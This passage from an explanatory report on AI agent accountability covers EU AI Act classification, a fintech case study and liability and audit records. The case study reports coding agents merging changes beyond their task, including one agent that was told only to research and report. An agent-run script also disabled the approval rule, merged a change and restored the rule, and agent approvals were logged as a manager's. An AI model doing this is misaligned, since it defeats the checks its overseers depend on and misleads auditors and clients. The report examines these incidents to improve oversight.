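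The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules apply. An agent is high-risk because of its intended purpose, however powerful its model is. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help to sort some examples:

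| Agent's purpose | Would Article 14 apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Rank job applicants | Probably |
| Assess a person's creditworthiness | Probably |
| Assess a company's creditworthiness | No, if it doesn't also evaluate people |
| Match a firm's invoices to payments | Probably not |
| Fix code for an online shop | Probably not |

So Article 14 would probably not cover most of the coding, email and shopping agents described so far. But an agent's classification can change with its task. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The rules don't cover private use, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

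The European Commission's draft guidelines would also treat several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting up the work. Adding a human approval step would not make a high-risk system low-risk. A general-purpose agent would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. That could include some popular assistants, but the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

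### When the approval came from an agent

Companies also use approvals to show auditors that a second person checked a change. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, describes what happened to this evidence when coding agents used people's accounts.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company controls its systems and protects its clients' data. The audit criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence, although the criteria don't require a second person.

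Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting automated updates to outside software. Every change had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. An agent had also worked on at least 57 of those 71 changes. GitHub, the platform that hosts the code, recorded each of the 71 approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji.

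Manji did decide on some of those 71 changes and had an agent pass the decisions on, but left others to agents and kept no record of which were which. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 were in the live product.

The agents could also change the rules they worked under, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, before the team consistently enforced the approval rule, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told only to research and report had merged two changes.

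Even when a person makes a real decision, the record of it can leave out their conditions. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

Manji designed the workflow and had the power to change it, and so is not in a moral crumple zone. The problem is that clients and auditors could mistake an agent's approval for a person's review. This case involves one team of three, described by its own manager, and no auditor has yet judged the evidence. But the same confusion can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

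### Reasons to hold users responsible

Only the user can prevent some mistakes. The bookkeeper chose the task, connected the email account and knew that the auditor should receive only totals. If the bookkeeper had never mentioned that restriction, no developer could have written a prompt that accounted for it. A user who lets an agent run any command without asking first has also accepted a risk.

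Users who never bear a loss have less reason to be careful. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

Making developers pay for all harm could also make agents less useful. Developers might charge more, refuse risky tasks or have agents ask for approval of nearly every action. Whether they would add prompts depends on how much a user's approval counts in court. Developers benefit from every prompt, even one that nobody reads, if approval shifts the loss to the user. If they have to pay regardless, they benefit from a prompt only when it prevents harm, but they also have more reason to refuse the task.

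*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes holding the people who configure an agent strictly liable, which means they would be responsible for harm without proof of carelessness. But the developer sets the defaults, the employer grants access and the user chooses permissions, so that rule alone doesn't determine how to divide the loss among them.

A better starting point is who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 to show the first rows of every attachment in the approval prompt, and users send 10 million attachments. That costs 2 cents per attachment, while the 20 seconds a user takes to open the file costs 33 cents if their time is worth $60 an hour. The developer should therefore bear much of the loss if the prompt hides the contents. If the prompt shows the rows clearly and the user approves them, the user is more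 responsible. An employer that could have blocked all outside attachments may also share responsibility.

Some laws already divide responsibility in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that splits it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only for discrimination claims over certain automated decisions.

### Records that show a real review

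The name and time on an approval show only whose account was used and when. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly says that organisation charts don't prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, their authority to decide, triggers for their intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

For an agent's actions, useful records would answer these questions:

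| Question | Useful record |
| --- | --- |
| Did a person decide? | An approval through an account or device that no agent can use |
| What did they see? | A saved copy of the prompt and the evidence it displayed |
| Did the agent do what they approved? | The exact file, recipient or code version, matched to what the agent sent or ran |
| What did they check? | A short note, such as "compared five invoices with the bank statement" |
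| Could they have refused? | Their authority to stop the agent, and examples of past refusals |
| Do they catch mistakes? | Results from planted mistakes and rechecks of random approvals |

Software outside the agent's control should produce these records wherever possible. As Manji pointed out, a record of a decision is not independent evidence if the agent could have written it. Manji proposed giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the approval rules, but had not yet tested these measures.

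The note about what the reviewer checked is the hardest to replace with an automatic log. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values.

How long a user took to approve an action can rule out a careful review more easily than it can prove one. Nobody can read 900 new lines of code in five seconds, but a user who leaves a prompt open for ten minutes may just have been away. Even a very quick approval can be reasonable if the user had already reviewed exactly the same change.

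Requiring a written note for every approval would bring back the fatigue that makes reviews unreliable, and many people would soon paste in the same sentence each time. If each note takes a minute and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, notes on 100 approvals would cost $100 a day, while notes on only the three riskiest would cost $3.
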